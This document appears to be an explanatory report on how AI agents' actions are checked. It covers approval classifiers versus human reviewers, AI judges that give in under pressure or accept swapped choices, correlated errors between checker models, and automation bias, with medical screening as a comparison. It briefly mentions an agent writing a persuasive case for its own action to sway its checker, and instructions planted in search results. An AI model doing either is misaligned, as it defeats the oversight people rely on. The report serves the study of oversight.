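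In Yan's study, unlike in Anthropic's, people did at least as well as the automated checker. Yan's participants had only 18 prompts to answer, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so they had less reason to approve by habit.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of flagged sessions in automatic mode, compared with 6.3% under manual approval. Automatic mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

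These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful, and the systems flagged all 10. If they flagged 159 sessions in total with manual approval and 417 in automatic mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally dangerous.

Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose automatic mode may have given their agents different work. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to its use for training and analysis. The model that graded the harm also judged whether the user had asked for it. If it treats a vague request as consent as readily as the classifier does, it will label some unwanted harm as requested, which would make automatic mode look safer than it is. The comparison is encouraging, but the controlled test is better evidence.

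### AI judges and preference labels

Many developers now have an AI judge label some or all of their preference data. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, a language model scores each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. An AI judge can't press the wrong button, but it can still give a label that doesn't match its own judgment.

Wu tested whether fifteen AI judges, all older than today's leading models, would accept a false account of their own choices. Each judge compared 200 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and explained its choices. Wu then replied as though the judge had chosen the other response ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked for more detail. Nine judges accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4.1% to 33% of the time.

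Wu's human participants missed 91% of swapped choices, but the AI judges had an advantage because their earlier answers were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter and no reasons, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted swapped choices rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other judges also became significantly worse, while six still caught nearly every swap.

Pressure had a much larger effect. Wu also described the judges' choices correctly but told them that the other response was much better and they should reconsider. Across the thirteen models that Wu tested properly, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

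A company that records the judge's first answer and never argues with it avoids this problem. An approval checker is more exposed, because the agent may have written a persuasive case for its own action. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's explanations before the classifier receives the conversation. It also removes the results of the agent's searches and commands, which could contain planted instructions. Without those results, the classifier sometimes can't tell whose job the agent is about to cancel. In Yang and colleagues' tests with a common checking procedure, stating the rule hardly helped with such cancellations on its own. Once the checker could also see those results, misses fell from 60% to 4%.

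People and AI judges can also divide up the labelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) began with pairs whose labels people had verified under strict rules. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have a model run any code, but made the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a reward model, found the verified pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs in a larger collection. AI judges then labelled the new pairs, given similar human-labelled examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

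They then filtered tens of millions more without human labelling, using the first-stage reward model and another trained only on human-verified labels. The final dataset had 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data averaged 79.3 across seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

When Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, they found that the human labels were important to its success. Automatic filtering worked at scale because it started from labels that people had checked. The filtering can still spread errors, since a pair that both reward models get wrong will look consistent.

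*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that using human labels to correct an AI judge's bias works better than mixing the two kinds of label. Suppose an AI judge chooses the longer response in 60% of 20,000 pairs. On another 1,000 pairs that people also label, the AI judge again chooses the longer response 60% of the time, but people choose it only 52% of the time. The simplest correction subtracts this 8-point difference from the AI judge's 60%, giving 52%. Mixing the labels would give 59.6%, because the AI labels outnumber the human ones twenty to one.

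The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the AI judge and the people agree on the 1,000 shared pairs. If they disagree on 20% of them, the 20,000 AI labels add about as much precision as 200 more human labels. If they disagree on 10%, the AI labels add about as much as 1,400.

### Breast cancer screening

The best-controlled evidence on people and machines checking together comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and helped them spot suspicious areas.

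| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI system reduced the share of cancers missed by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, without increasing false alarms. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research.

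Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers may have grown too slowly to appear before the next screening, so the trial is stronger evidence of better detection than of better health.

Another study gives more direct evidence that the machine's errors differ from people's. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system, run on 115,973 British scans, detected 25% of the cancers that had come to light between screenings. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, caught 5% of what the classifier missed. Automated checkers don't tire, but they can become less accurate when the material changes. When the researchers tried Google's system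 in working clinics, they had to adjust its threshold because the scans differed from the earlier ones.

Researchers have not settled whether radiologists should see the AI's result before they read a scan. In the Swedish trial, the AI system supported radiologists as they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial in which radiologists read the scans without knowing the AI's result. Any scan the AI scored as risky went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked it. Two radiologists and the AI did better than standard reading. Both arrangements can work, but nobody has compared them within one trial.

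### Shared blind spots

Unlike a tumour, the command that an approval checker judges comes from an AI system. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and checker, and the other two products used models from the same company. If the agent wrongly treats a folder as safe to delete, a closely related checker may make the same mistake.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their error rates on false claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

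$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In one set of measurements across 15 models, pairs from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but their rate of shared errors was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another way of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from different families shared errors slightly more often than pairs from the same family.

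The formula shows why changing model families does so little. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. That figure rises to 8.2% at a correlation of 0.26 and 9.8% at 0.36. If both error rates fell to 15% and the correlation stayed at 0.36, it would be 6.8%. A company choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

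*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Adding more checkers is of limited help when they make similar errors. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Human reviewers may share an AI checker's blind spots, because AI systems learn from people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that an AI system trained on flawed human supervision will repeat the supervisors' errors, and that later human reviewers are unlikely to catch them. It also warns that AI systems make errors unlike those people make, which reviewers may struggle to recognise. This difference makes AI systems useful for checking human work, but it also makes their own work harder for people to check.

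Companies can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Companies could test permission checkers in a similar way, by asking both whether an action is within what the user authorised and whether it goes beyond it. The method can't detect a shared error when both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

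Some checks avoid the problem by not using a language model. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic tests for properties that can be checked without judgement. A short program can compare an upload's destination with a list of approved addresses, and the result doesn't depend on whether the agent thinks the address looks trustworthy.

### Whether a checker makes people careless

People tend to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations can make this worse, because a fluent explanation increases trust whether or not it is correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often did not run the test that would have exposed a hidden fault. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more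 of the faults on some than on others.

Mitchell and colleagues question the argument that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They say a search engine gives people documents to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

At least for clearly dangerous commands, adding a classifier can reduce misses even if the human reviewer becomes careless. If either the classifier or the reviewer can block an action, the pair can't miss more than the classifier does alone, which was 11% in Anthropic's test. A company whose reviewer used to miss 30% would still be safer than before if that reviewer stopped reading altogether. Carelessness could cancel the benefit only if the reviewer had previously missed fewer than 11%.

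That protection is much weaker when the checker is poor. Suppose the checker misses 54% of harmful actions, as Claude Code's did on the ambiguous tasks, and a reviewer who used to miss 30% relaxes and starts missing 86.4%. If their errors are independent, 47% of harmful actions get through.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the earlier example, 20,000 irreversible actions included 40 harmful ones, and a reviewer who weighed misses against needless refusals let 17 through. With the classifier in front, only about 4.4 harmful actions would reach the reviewer, or 1 in 4,500 actions reviewed. Because harmful actions would be so rare, the same reviewer would miss 82% of them, letting about 3.6 through and stopping less than one while answering 20,000 prompts.

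The calculation assumes that a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal. If it is 10,000 times as bad, as it might be with a bank's payment records, the reviewer should miss only 8% of the harmful actions that remain. The reviewer would also refuse 27% of the harmless ones, and someone would then have to look at those roughly 5,400 actions again.
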